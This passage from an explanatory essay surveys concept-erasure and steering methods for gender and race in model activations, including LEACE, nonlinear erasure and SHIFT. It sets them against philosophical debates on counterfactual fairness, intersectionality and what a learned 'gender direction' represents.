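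Yet the activations still reveal everyone's gender. Among nurses, the women are at 0.7 and the men at 1.3. Among surgeons, the women are at −0.3 and the men at 0.3. Anyone who knows a person's profession can therefore tell their gender from the activation. A nonlinear classifier can do so without knowing the profession, by assigning −0.3 and 0.7 to women and 0.3 and 1.3 to men.

Even a linear rule can guess accurately. A cut-off at 0.5 separates the nurses from the surgeons, and a rule that guesses all the nurses are women and all the surgeons are men is right 80% of the time. Logistic regression doesn't find this rule because its measure of error also depends on how far each person is from the cut-off. The people the rule gets wrong are four times as far from the cut-off as the others, but there are a quarter as many of them, so the two effects cancel out. The claim that a linear rule does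 no better than a constant guess is therefore about convex measures of error, and it doesn't rule out accurate guesses.

In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) studied further classifiers trained on guarded activations, for example to predict professions. They proved that a classifier with two classes can't leak the erased label under certain assumptions, but one with more classes can. In the example above, a linear classifier with four classes could give each of the four values its own class, and a person's class would then reveal their gender.

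To test this, Ravfogel and colleagues erased gender from BERT's activations for online biographies and searched for classifiers that still leaked it. Classifiers with four to eight classes recovered gender almost completely. These classifiers were built only to leak gender, and ordinary ones that distinguished between two professions leaked much less. But the result matters for language models because their last step is a linear classifier with tens of thousands of classes, one for each possible next token. A model could in principle still use gender at that step even when its activations are linearly guarded.

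### Erasing across everyone or within each profession

LEACE equalises the average activations of all women and all men. A researcher could instead equalise the averages of women and men in the same profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that doing both is generally impossible. If the task (here, identifying the profession) is associated with the attribute to erase, activations that still contain linear information about the task can't be linearly guarded both overall and within each class of the task.

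The example of the nurses and surgeons shows why. If the activations are guarded within each profession, then for any linear score, female and male surgeons have the same average, a, and female and male nurses have the same average, a + d. Since 80% of the women are nurses, the women's average is a + 0.8d. Only 20% of the men are nurses, so the men's average is a + 0.2d. These are equal only if d = 0, which means the score doesn't distinguish nurses from surgeons on average. The argument works for any two groups with different shares of nurses.

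He and colleagues also provide a version of LEACE that erases within each class of the task. In the example, it gives every nurse the activation (1, 0.8) and every surgeon (0, 0.2), where the second number is the share of women in the profession. Female and male nurses now have identical activations, and the profession is as clear as before. But anyone can still guess gender from profession with 80% accuracy.

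Which version is better depends on the purpose. An employer who wants a system to treat equally qualified women and men alike would want erasure within each profession. A hospital that wants to share records without revealing patients' gender might prefer overall erasure, despite its drawbacks. The choice also depends on whether someone's profession can be part of their gender, as it could on Stoljar's cluster account but not on Byrne's.

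The experiments by He and colleagues all use images. In one, the task was to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and the attribute to erase was whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for that condition. LEACE reduced a linear classifier's AUROC for the diagnosis from 0.907 to 0.731, while erasure within each diagnosis reduced it only to 0.865. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the strongest attackers could still detect the tube about equally well after either method, with AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.767, down from 0.870 before erasure. Erasing within each class had a much smaller advantage over LEACE for pairs of facial features in celebrity photographs, where most pairs were only weakly associated. The theorem applies to vectors of any kind, including a language model's activations, but the loss in performance could be different for text.

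Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove gender from BERT's activations for biographies of people in 28 professions. Consistent with the theorem, a linear classifier could then predict gender no better than chance. The accuracy of a profession classifier fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap in how often it correctly identified women and men in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they retrained the profession classifier on the erased activations, its accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap to 0.158. LEACE equalises average activations across all women and all men, so it doesn't prevent a new classifier from treating female and male nurses differently.

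### Nonlinear erasure

To stop nonlinear classifiers from recovering gender, a method has to match the whole distribution of activations for women and men, not just the averages. Three recent methods attempt this.

In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) look for a smaller subspace in which the two groups are as similar as possible, measured by a distance between distributions that is zero only when they are identical. Their best results come from applying a form of LEACE first. The researcher chooses how many dimensions to keep, and keeping fewer usually erases more information about gender but also more of everything else.

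*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) describes Obliviator, a method that trains a series of small networks to transform the activations step by step. Each network reduces a measure of statistical dependence between the activations and the label, and is trained to preserve other information. Obliviator can also use task labels, such as professions, to determine what to preserve.

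In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham train one network to compress each activation into a code and another to rebuild the activation from the code and the person's gender. The second network already has the gender label, so the code doesn't need to contain it. Training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × dependence between code and gender

where λ sets how strongly to penalise the dependence. The code is the erased representation.

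All three papers report results for BERT on the same collection of biographies. In Saillenfest and Lemberger's tests, before erasure, a nonlinear classifier identified gender 99.4% of the time, and another identified profession 80.0% of the time. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time. The figures for Obliviator come from the comparison by Simai and colleagues, who took them at a similar level of erasure.

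| Method | Accuracy on gender after erasure | Accuracy on profession after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Saillenfest and Lemberger, keeping 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Saillenfest and Lemberger, keeping 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Simai and colleagues | about 56% | about 74% |

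The loss in profession accuracy has therefore fallen quickly, from about 15 percentage points or more to about 6. It also varies between models. For activations from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, Simai and colleagues kept profession accuracy at 76.3% with gender accuracy at about 57%. For Llama-3.2-1B, they kept profession accuracy at about 81%, but gender accuracy was about 63%, so more of the gender information may have remained.

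The experiments on race use tweets labelled as African American English or Standard American English, so success means only that a classifier can no longer recognise the dialect. On one version of this dataset, Saillenfest and Lemberger reduced a classifier's accuracy at identifying the dialect from 88.0% to 57.2%, where chance is 50%. Accuracy at identifying whether a tweet was happy or sad fell from 75.8% to 70.2%. In their tests, two older methods did better on both measures, with 53.7% for dialect and 73.9% for sentiment. Akbari and colleagues brought dialect accuracy close to chance, with little loss on the task when they used task labels.

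None of these methods has a guarantee as firm as LEACE's. Saillenfest and Lemberger show that the classifiers they trained failed to recover the label, but a better classifier might succeed. Obliviator has a stronger theoretical basis, because its measure of dependence is zero only if the activations and the label are independent. But it has to estimate that measure from a limited sample and may not reduce it to zero.

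Simai and colleagues prove that if the code is independent of gender and the second network can rebuild every activation perfectly, then the code contains no information about gender and as much as possible about everything else. They assume that everything worth keeping is already independent of gender, which isn't true of professions. They acknowledge that this assumption is idealised, and small violations of it did only a little harm in simulations. They don't prove that training will achieve the required independence and perfect reconstruction.

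LEACE's guarantee covers only the data used to fit it. When He and colleagues tested linear classifiers on new images after applying LEACE, the classifiers did slightly better than chance, with average AUROCs of 0.538 to 0.554.

Akbari and colleagues noticed that erasing gender reduced accuracy less in more capable models. They suggest that the loss comes from associations a particular model has learned and may not reflect a real link between gender and profession. That can be only partly right, because as long as most nurses are women, a representation that identifies every nurse also gives some information about gender. In a nonlinear version of their theorem, He and colleagues prove that if a representation is fully independent of gender and still contains information about profession, it must contain information about gender within some profession. The accuracies in the table pool all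 the professions, so they can't reveal this. A researcher could look for it by training a gender classifier on the erased representations of nurses' biographies alone.

These three methods also transform activations that researchers have already extracted from a model, usually to train another classifier on them, so the model's own computation stays the same. Erasing a label while a model is running is harder, because later layers may recreate information erased from an earlier one. Belrose and colleagues deal with this by fitting LEACE to one layer at a time and passing the edited activations on to the next. They tested this only with parts of speech and call for tests with narrower concepts.

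### Letting people choose what to remove

All the methods so far aim to remove anything that helps predict the label. This fails completely when the label and the task coincide. If every nurse in the data were a woman and every surgeon a man, removing all linear information about gender would also remove all linear information about profession. In the example above, LEACE would turn every activation into (0.5, 0.5).

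In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Samuel Marks and colleagues avoided this problem by relying on human judgement, in a method they called SHIFT. They trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses on biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, and it learned to rely heavily on gender. They then used sparse autoencoders to find the features that contributed most to its decisions. A person looked at the texts on which each feature was active, and the researchers ablated the features this person judged irrelevant to the profession, mainly ones about gender.

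After this, the classifier relied mostly on profession. When the researchers also retrained it, it did about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data. SHIFT needed no biographies of male nurses or female professors, because a person used their understanding of the features to separate gender from profession.

The result also depends on how the person selecting the features understands gender. A feature that is active on "she" and "her" is easy to judge, but a feature for childcare could be about gender, a nurse's work with children, or both. Someone who thinks of gender as a cluster that includes social roles might remove it, while someone who thinks of gender as a matter of sex might keep it as a fact about the job. The texts on which a feature is most active can also give a misleading picture of what it represents, and if the autoencoder has no separate feature for gender, people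 can't select one. SHIFT does make the decisions visible, so other researchers can examine the same features and disagree about particular ones. With LEACE, the decision is made in the labeling, and what the method erases depends on what the labels track.

### Erasure as a social harm

Researchers who study bias also use "erasure" to mean the harm done when a system leaves out or obscures a group of people, their language or their history. In *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) give the example of British newspapers that described the diver Tom Daley as gay when his public statements at the time suggested he was bisexual. Dev and colleagues use the word in this sense when they discuss language technologies that obscure nonbinary identities.

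Liu and colleagues define this kind of erasure by comparing a system's output with alternatives it could have produced. An output erases a person, group or topic if it gives them less emphasis than an alternative would, and so does more to reproduce a social or historical pattern that ought not to continue. The output must also be of a kind that should reflect the missing information. For example, a summary doesn't erase someone's nationality if the original article never mentioned it. Liu and colleagues stress that the comparison involves a moral judgement, so people who disagree about which patterns are harmful will also disagree about whether erasure has occurred.

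Concept erasure, by contrast, is a property of activations and labels, and either kind of erasure can occur without the other. A model's activations might clearly distinguish nonbinary people from others even if its summaries never mention that anyone is nonbinary. A company could also remove race from the activations of a system that ranks loan applications without leaving anyone out.

Removing a category from a model's activations could cause social harm. Suppose a model summarises an article about a town where Black residents were denied mortgages because of their race. If someone has ablated the model's race directions, it might write only that some residents were denied mortgages, which would miss the point of the article. An intervention that makes a model fairer when it ranks job applicants could therefore make it worse at describing discrimination.

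## Can a category be changed while everything else is held fixed?

Researchers who push a model's activations along a race direction may describe the result as the same applicant with a different race. People make a similar comparison when they ask whether a university would have admitted a woman if she had been a man. Some philosophers and sociologists think such comparisons are confused, because race and gender are not separate parts of a person that could change while the rest stayed the same. They developed this argument for causal models of society, so it may not apply to activations.

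### The Berkeley admissions case

In the 1970s, graduate programmes at Berkeley admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. The gap vanished within departments, and some departments admitted women at slightly higher rates than men. Women were more likely than men to apply to departments with many applicants for each place.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl represents this case with a diagram in which sex affects admission by two routes. One is direct, and Pearl treats it as intentional discrimination. The other runs through the applicant's choice of department. As equations,

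D = f(S)

A = g(S, D)

where S is sex, D is department and A is admission. To measure the direct effect in mathematics, a researcher imagines making everyone apply to that department. The researcher then compares the admission rate if every applicant wrote "male" on the form with the rate if every applicant wrote "female".

The calculation relies on modularity, the assumption that changing one part of a causal system leaves the other parts working as before. Sending everyone to the mathematics department replaces the first equation, and the second must stay the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this assumption fails for sex, by which they mean the social grouping that many writers call gender. Their argument has four steps:

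1. A diagram with separate arrows from sex to department and from sex to admission implies that someone could cut one arrow without affecting the other.
2. Sex would then have to exist on its own, keeping its meaning and its remaining effects after the cut.
3. But many of its supposed effects, such as the tendency for more men than women to apply to mathematics, are part of what sex is as a social status.
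4. Changing them therefore changes what sex is, so there is no "sex on its own" whose direct effect a researcher could measure.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare sex with being Catholic. If a diagram treated Sunday Mass as a separate effect of being Catholic, modularity would imply that all Catholics could switch to Saturday services at a synagogue and Catholicism would otherwise work as before. They accept that an individual Catholic can skip Mass or reject papal infallibility, but argue that if every Catholic did so, the category itself would become something else, much as a water molecule that loses a hydrogen nucleus becomes a hydroxide ion.

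The third step is the most disputable. If women are adult human females, as Byrne holds, the pattern of applications results from how society treats females and isn't part of being female. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann don't fully defend the social view, but they argue that discrimination would be hard to understand without it. An admissions officer who rejected people with attached earlobes would be irrational or unkind, but this would be the kind of discrimination that worries people about sex or race only if society also treated such people as, for example, unsuited to mathematics.

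This shows that social practices help explain why discrimination is wrong, but not that the practices are part of the category. A critic can say that attached earlobes would be the same trait in both societies, and that rejecting people for them is worse in the second because it adds to an existing disadvantage.

### Race and counterfactual fairness

Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed a definition of fairness in 2017 that depends on being able to imagine someone with a different race. A prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair to a person with race a and other attributes x if, for every other race a′ and every possible prediction y,

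P(Ŷ = y with race set to a | x, a) = P(Ŷ = y with race set to a′ | x, a)

Suppose a law school uses a system that predicts applicants' first-year grades from their race, sex, college grades and entrance test scores. To apply the definition, we work out what the system would have predicted for the same applicant if they had been of another race. We hold fixed the background factors that don't depend on race, but let college grades and test scores change if race affects them.

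Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask which theories of race would allow a person's race to be changed while everything else is held fixed. They argue that sceptics about race can't accept such a change, because sceptics think there are no races. Constructivists think of race in terms of its role in social hierarchies, so they arguably can't vary it separately from those hierarchies. The remaining view is that race is a biological attribute, which Kasirzadeh and Smart reject as outdated.

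Other theories of race have been ruled out too quickly. If race is a social position, as Haslanger holds, we can imagine the same person in a different position, although much else in their life would probably change too. A sceptic about race such as Appiah could ask how people would have treated someone who had been given a different racial label.

Kasirzadeh and Smart make the stronger point that whether a counterfactual claim is true can depend on which imagined alternative counts as similar to reality. For example, if Nora had not been Latina, she might have had different parents, or the same parents but a different surname. The claim that a university would then have admitted her could be true in one case and false in the other, and the definition of fairness does not determine which to use.

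In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020) add that race is relational, meaning that it belongs to institutions and relations between people as much as to individuals. They also argue that race has several dimensions, and that a person's race can differ from one dimension to another. Their list of dimensions draws on work by the sociologist Wendy Roth.

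| Dimension | What it means | An outcome it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | How people describe their own race in their own words | Voting |
| Self-classification | The box they tick on a form | Disease rates |
| Observed race, from appearance | What others assume on sight | Racial profiling |
| Observed race, from interaction | What others infer from language, accent or surname | Workplace discrimination |
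| Reflected race | What people think others assume about them | Perceived discrimination |
| Phenotype | Features such as skin colour and hair texture | Discrimination by skin tone |

Changing a surname changes only a clue to one of these. Hanna and colleagues also cite evidence that people's arrest records affect how they identify racially. A diagram with an arrow only from race to arrest would miss this effect.

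### Can researchers vary a part of race, or a signal of it?

Defenders of race and sex as causes point out that a cause needn't be something people can manipulate. The Moon causes tides, although nobody can move it. Clark and Madelyn Glymour defended the causal view in *Race and Sex Are Causes* (2014), and Pearl likewise holds that practical limits on manipulation don't rule out a cause. This is a good reply to the slogan "no causation without manipulation", but it doesn't answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection that the category would not survive being changed while everything else is held fixed, whether or not anyone could make that change.

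In *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (2016), Maya Sen and Omar Wasow suggest treating race as a bundle of elements, some of which researchers can vary separately, such as a person's name or dialect. Changing the name on one résumé doesn't change what the name means, because society stays the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann could object that an element gets its meaning from the rest of the bundle, so a name associated with Black Americans would mean something different in a society without racial hierarchy. However, their own distinction between an individual Catholic and Catholicism allows for experiments that change a single résumé and leave society as it is.

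A related reply is that experiments on discrimination vary perceived race, or a signal of race, rather than race itself. Naftali Weinberger develops a version of this reply in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (2022), and Kusner and colleagues also appeal to perceived race. Kasirzadeh and Smart answer that researchers must still say what race is before they can say what it means to perceive it.

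That answer is a stronger objection to the interpretation of the experiment than to the experiment itself. Researchers can find that employers respond differently to two names without a theory of race, but they need some account of race to conclude that it explains the difference.

### From people to activations

A researcher can always add a vector to an activation, so the intervention h′ = h + αw is well defined regardless of what race is. The model is also modular in the mechanical sense that changing an activation at layer 18 doesn't change the weights of the later layers, which still contain what they learned about race. In this respect steering is like changing one résumé, and the argument about Berkeley doesn't rule it out. The dispute is about whether "same person, different race" accurately describes the result.

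The best case for that description is that a language model judging a written application has only the text, so race can affect its decision only through what the text suggests. If steering has the same effect as rewriting those parts of the text, "same application, different racial signal" seems a fair description, and it doesn't require a theory of race.

*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* provides some support for this for gender. In one test, four models judged the credit risk of 1,000 loan applicants. For Llama-3.1-8B, stating that an applicant was female instead of male lowered the predicted chance of bad credit by only 0.7 percentage points. Using names given only to girls instead of names given only to boys lowered it by 4.3 points, and each unit of steering towards female lowered it by 5.1 points. The effects of names and steering were less similar in size in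 some other models, but they were always in the same direction, even in one model where stating the gender had the opposite effect.

The evidence on race is less favourable. In the test with invented defendants, describing a defendant as Black lowered the conviction rates of all four models, while steering towards Black raised them by 2 to 20 points per unit. Models may have learned to be cautious when a prompt mentions race explicitly, and steering may bypass this caution. If so, both effects are real, but at least one includes more than a change in the defendant's race.

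There is also a problem about what a race vector should contain. Suppose a model represents each mortgage applicant with three numbers, for a racial label, for living in a poor neighbourhood and for credit history. It scores applications by the formula

score = credit history − 0.5 × neighbourhood

If Black applicants live in poor neighbourhoods more often, the difference between the average activations might be (1, 0.6, 0). Adding this vector lowers an applicant's score by 0.3. If a researcher first removes the neighbourhood part, the vector becomes (1, 0, 0), and adding it doesn't change the score.

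This has the same structure as the Berkeley case, where the overall gap disappeared within departments. On Hardimon's minimal account of race, where someone lives now is separate from their race, so the shorter vector is the right one. If residential segregation is part of what race is in the United States, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's approach would allow, the shorter vector leaves out part of what the researcher wanted to study. Measuring the activations can't settle which account of race is right. Researchers can still report both results and say what each vector changes, which is more informative than calling either result the effect of race.

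### Side effects of steering

Researchers who agree on what should stay fixed must still check that it does. Suppose later layers measure some other property along a direction g. Adding αw to the activation changes that measurement by α(g · w). The measurement stays the same only if w is at right angles to g, and w must also be at right angles to the direction for every other property the model uses. Because later layers are not linear, the formula is approximate and works best when αw is small.

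In *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), an early test on a large commercial model, Anthropic researchers turned 29 features related to social bias up and down in Claude 3 Sonnet. Some features changed the model's answers on subjects other than the intended one. For example, a feature for awareness of gender bias also affected age bias. Another feature, for neutrality, reduced bias on nine social dimensions, which is useful for making a model fairer but also shows that one feature can affect many categories at once.

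Training can change what steering affects. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, steering against stereotypes initially suppressed stereotypical answers, as intended, but after the models were fine-tuned it mainly suppressed unrelated answers. A bias score that counted only stereotypical answers could miss this change. Side effects may also appear only with unfamiliar inputs. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* reports that steering largely preserved related behaviour in ordinary tests but consistently failed to do so when the inputs changed. Those tests concerned excessive refusals and false statements, not identity.

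*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* gives a more reassuring result for its credit task, where steering gender had little effect on how much a model's predictions depended on other facts about the applicant, such as credit history. Researchers estimated the share of the variation in predictions that came from each fact, on a scale from 0 to 1. Steering changed the shares for the most important facts by at most 0.01, compared with up to 0.02 for stating the gender and up to 0.07 for adding a name.

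This suggests that steering left the model's use of those facts mostly intact, but the test can't detect every side effect. If steering also made every applicant seem equally more likely to work part time, the predictions would all shift by a similar amount and the variation between applicants would hardly change.

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict, before any steering, which features would steer cleanly. The study measured the stability and collateral spread of 300 SAE features in each of four models. Stability was how consistently a feature changed the model's output across different texts, with 1 meaning the same kind of change every time. Collateral spread was how many other features moved, relative to the size of the effect on the output.

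Duan trained a simple statistical model to predict which features would be clean, using facts available in advance, such as how closely a feature's direction resembled those of other features and how directly it affected the next word. In GPT-2, the features predicted to be clean had a stability of 0.61 on new texts, compared with 0.54 for those predicted to be messy, and about 13% less collateral spread. In Llama-3.1-8B, the predicted-clean features had about 26% less collateral spread, but their stability was only 0.22, barely above the 0.21 for the others. The same push changed Llama's output quite differently in different texts.

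The best predictor of collateral spread also varied between models. In GPT-2 it was crowding, which is how similar a feature's direction is to those of other features, while in Llama it was the feature's direct effect on the next word. Duan studied features of all kinds, so the results don't show whether changing gender or race features causes more or less collateral spread than changing most others. Crowding is still a reason to expect collateral spread if gender and race directions are close to those for occupations, places or opinions.

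### Is a Black woman's position the sum of two parts?

Changing race while holding gender fixed is harder if gender works differently for people of different races, and the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw argued in 1989 that it does. She introduced the term "intersectionality" for how forms of disadvantage such as racism and sexism combine. One of her examples was a lawsuit by Black women against General Motors. The court rejected their claim of sex discrimination because the company had hired women, even though those women were white.

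A simplified employer shows why two separate effects may not be enough. It hires white men, white women for the office and Black men for the factory, but no Black women. Let y be 1 for each group that it hires and 0 otherwise. The interaction between race and gender is

y(Black woman) − y(Black man) − y(white woman) + y(white man) = 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1

The employer hires white women and Black men at the same rate as white men. Adding the effects of gender and race therefore predicts that it hires Black women at that rate too, but it hires none.

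The same formula works with average activations in place of y. The result is zero only if the vector from men to women is the same for Black and white people. Otherwise, a single gender vector will be wrong for at least one of the groups, and removing race and gender separately can leave their interaction behind.

For example, suppose the averages are (0, 0, 0) for white men, (0, 1, 0) for white women, (1, 0, 0) for Black men and (1, 1, 1) for Black women. If the four groups are the same size, the race difference is (1, 0, 0.5) and the gender difference is (0, 1, 0.5). Ablating everything along these two vectors leaves one direction, (−0.5, −0.5, 1). White women and Black men score −0.5 along it, and Black women and white men score 0.

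Black and white people now have the same average, as do women and men, so the activations are linearly guarded for race and for gender. Yet an employer could use the remaining score to hire only white women and Black men, and its hiring rates would still be equal by race and by gender. Michael Kearns and colleagues called this kind of problem fairness gerrymandering, and *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) acknowledges it as a risk of using a one-dimensional gender vector.

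Separate tests can miss such a problem. *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (2026) describes an image model that highlights whatever a text prompt names. Given pictures of four women of different races and the prompt "the man", it selected the Black woman 75.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. When shown one picture at a time, it recognised gender correctly in 94–99% of cases for every race, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem.

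Other reports of intersectional bias may be mistaken. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) criticises audits that report an interaction whenever a model's output shifts further for a combination of identities than for either identity alone. Suppose a model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher on depression. If the effects add, it rates a Muslim woman higher by both amounts, which puts her √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the starting point. That is further than either identity alone, so these audits would report an interaction even though there is none.

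One study had 13 open models rate 10,000 invented Indian people on personality and mental health, then compared the ratings for 738 pairs of identities with the sum of each identity's separate effect. On average, 3.0% of the pairs departed from the sum by more than chance would explain. The largest group of interactions involved gender identity and sexual orientation. In a further test that changed only the identity labels, caste and class also interacted in 12 of the models.

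The remaining 97% may include interactions too small to detect. Whether effects add also depends on the scale used to measure them. Suppose being a woman and being Black each double a 10% risk of rejection, and a Black woman's risk is 40%. The two effects multiply exactly, but adding them predicts a risk of only 30%.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, compared eight models with people's answers to American opinion surveys. In the surveys, the opinions of a group such as Black Republicans differed from the national average by roughly the sum of the differences for Black people and for Republicans. Crenshaw's argument concerns how people are harmed, not how they answer surveys, so this finding doesn't refute it.

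But when the models were told to answer as people with two identities, they mostly behaved as if they had been given only one. A single identity explained their errors better than the sum of both in 75–82% of cases. They were especially likely to neglect race and religion, although these made the most difference to real people's opinions. Explicitly asking two of the models to combine both identities didn't help.

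The two studies seem to disagree, because a model that ignores one of two identities is not adding their effects. However, one study's task was to rate a described person's anxiety, while the other's was to predict how a thousand people would answer a survey. Rahul and colleagues also counted only departures from addition that were large enough to stand out among hundreds of tests.

Neither study examined activations, and Rennard and Xypolopoulos leave open whether the models fail to represent the neglected identity or represent it without using it. A direct test of whether identity directions add would compare the gender vector from texts about Black people with the one from texts about white people, at every layer. Tests of a model's answers can't replace this, because even if the vectors add perfectly at a middle layer, later nonlinear layers can still produce answers about Black women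 that neither vector predicts.

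## Whose definition does a direction follow when people disagree?

Suppose a researcher labels the subjects of 1,000 biographies as women or men twice, once by gender identity and once by sex, and the labels differ for 20 people. A probe that matches the identity labels perfectly will still score 98% against the sex labels, so a high score against one set of labels doesn't show that the probe follows that definition.

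Ordinary mistakes make the rules even harder to tell apart. A probe that scores 98% by the sex rule might follow the identity rule without error, or it might follow the sex rule and misread 20 other biographies. Only the 20 disputed cases can settle this. Since there are just two labels, the probe's answer in each disputed case must match one rule and contradict the other. If it matches the identity rule in k of them, then

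accuracy by identity − accuracy by sex = (2k − 20) / 1,000

because a mistake about anyone else lowers both accuracies equally. The gap can never exceed two percentage points. Twenty cases are also few. A probe that answered them at random would match one of the rules at least 15 times in about 4% of tests.

### Five things a gender direction might represent

The category can be defined by identity or by sex. A direction might instead represent something that often accompanies the category, and a high score is compatible with any of the following.

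| Possible content | In the biographies | A case that would set it apart |
|---|---|---|
| The category itself | Being a woman, whatever that turns out to involve | Someone whom everybody has classified wrongly |
| How people classify | Whom others treat as a woman | The same person in a place where people classify differently |
| How writers use the word | Whom the training text calls "woman" or "she" | Someone whom neighbours treat as a woman but newspapers call a man |
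| The annotators' rule | Which pronoun the biography contains | A woman's biography in the first person |
| A style | How people usually write about women | A man's biography in the same style |

Researchers can construct the last two cases by editing texts, much as Klein did with surgeons and nurses. The first case is harder because a researcher must already know what would make a classification right in order to find someone whom everybody has classified wrongly.

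### Manifest and operative concepts

People can also follow a different definition from the one they would give. Haslanger (2005), in *What Are We Talking About?*, gives the example of tardiness at her son's school. Officially, pupils were tardy if they arrived after the 8:25 bell. But on Wednesdays her son's teacher didn't hand in the attendance sheet until after the first period, so pupils who arrived before then weren't marked tardy. Haslanger calls the explicit, public definition the manifest concept, and the one people follow in practice the operative concept. A third, the target concept, is the one that would best serve people's legitimate purposes.

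She thinks the manifest and operative concepts of race and gender differ. In her view, people use these concepts to track social positions, though most believe they are tracking something natural. This would explain how a constructionist definition could be correct and still surprise competent speakers. The point matters because, as Diaz-Leon (2012) observes in *Social Kinds, Conceptual Analysis, and the Operative Concept*, the dispute between constructionists and those who think the word "race" refers to nothing depends partly on what the word means.

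Haslanger's argument relies on semantic externalism, the view that what people mean depends partly on their surroundings. In Hilary Putnam's example, people who knew no chemistry still meant H₂O by "water", because that was the stuff in their rivers. Haslanger extends this to social terms. Speakers fix what a term refers to with standard cases, or paradigms, and the term then covers everything of the same objective type, meaning a group with more unity than a random collection. Someone who thinks that all evergreens have needles is therefore mistaken, because holly is an evergreen without needles. Externalism doesn't settle whether the type that "woman" refers to is social, as Haslanger believes, or biological, as Byrne does.

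A trained probe has a similar structure. The labelling instructions are the manifest concept, the labelled examples are the paradigms, and the distinction the trained direction captures is the operative concept. If annotators are told to label gender identity but go by pronouns instead, the probe will learn to detect pronouns.

This would not obviously be an error. Haslanger describes a university rule that lets students take an "incomplete" only if they have submitted 80% of the work. Many teachers grant incompletes for less. Strict colleagues call those incompletes mistakes, while others say that the practice determines what an incomplete is. Researchers could disagree about the probe in the same way, since a result that is wrong according to the instructions may be correct judged by what the annotators did.

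Paradigms also usually belong to more than one type. The 980 undisputed people fit both the identity rule and the sex rule. Haslanger suggests that speakers can resolve this by specifying what kind of type they mean, or that the most objective type is perhaps the default. A probe's training may instead favour a mixture of features, as Kumar and colleagues showed, so the probe could learn a distinction that matches neither rule and that nobody would defend as a definition.

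### What makes a direction represent one thing and not another?

*What the hell is a representation, anyway?* gives the simple example of a vision model that recognises dogs, which might represent dogs or things that look fluffy. Harding's three criteria (information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation) help distinguish these possibilities, but each is hard to apply when two definitions cover nearly the same things.

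Harding measures information by how much an activation reduces uncertainty about a label. If each rule counts half of the 1,000 people as women, someone's label is worth one bit. An activation that revealed the identity label with certainty would leave a 2% chance of error about the sex label. It would therefore carry

1 + 0.02 log₂ 0.02 + 0.98 log₂ 0.98 ≈ 0.86 bits

about sex. By this measure the direction carries a great deal of information about both.

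Harding proposes testing whether a model uses information about a property by reducing that information, leaving the activation otherwise unchanged, and checking whether the model performs its task worse. Almost any change that removes information about gender identity will also remove information about sex, so the researcher again has to look at the disputed cases.

Whether an activation misrepresents an input depends on the task. In Harding's account, misrepresentation occurs when an activation causes later layers to process the input as if it had a label that it doesn't have, which typically makes the model perform worse. For someone whose gender is disputed, the right answer depends on the newspaper's choice of pronoun if the task is to predict the next word of an article, and on anatomy if the task is to decide whom to invite for prostate screening. Harding deliberately leaves the choice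 of task to the researcher. She also notes that language models are trained in several stages with different objectives, which makes it unclear what their internal states are for.

Some philosophers would drop the misrepresentation criterion. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps conditions close to Harding's other two but argues that misrepresentation explains nothing by itself. A direction could then represent gender even if nobody could say which people of disputed gender it misrepresents. Williams and colleagues recommend other theories, based on structure, to interpretability researchers. On these theories, what a direction represents depends on whether its relations to other directions mirror relations in the world, such as those between women, mothers and daughters.

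### Four answers

These ideas support at least four answers to the question of whose definition a direction follows. The answers extend published arguments about language, race and neural networks to directions for social categories.

One answer is that a direction can represent the category itself, even when people disagree about its definition. This follows from Haslanger's externalism if that view also applies to AI systems, and *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) develops a version of externalism intended to apply to them. People once disagreed completely about what water was, but they were all talking about water, and a model trained on their writing could have had a direction for it. Likewise, even if "woman" is an essentially contested concept, a direction could represent women and still misclassify some of them.

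It is hard to say what connects the direction to the category. *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024) points out that externalism fits human languages partly because of how speakers behave, for example by deferring to experts who correct them. If they didn't, an internalist theory would fit better. A model might have nothing comparable. If the connection does exist, there is a correct answer about the 20 disputed people, but we can't tell from the connection what that answer is.

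A more sceptical answer is that a direction represents only the practice of classifying people. A model trained on records of witch trials could have a direction for "witch" that separated the accused from their accusers and helped to predict what happened to them, even though there were no witches. Race may be similar, since Appiah holds that racial labels shape people's lives even if no races correspond to them. A model learns about race only from texts whose writers were already classifying people, so that practice seems enough to explain the experimental results.

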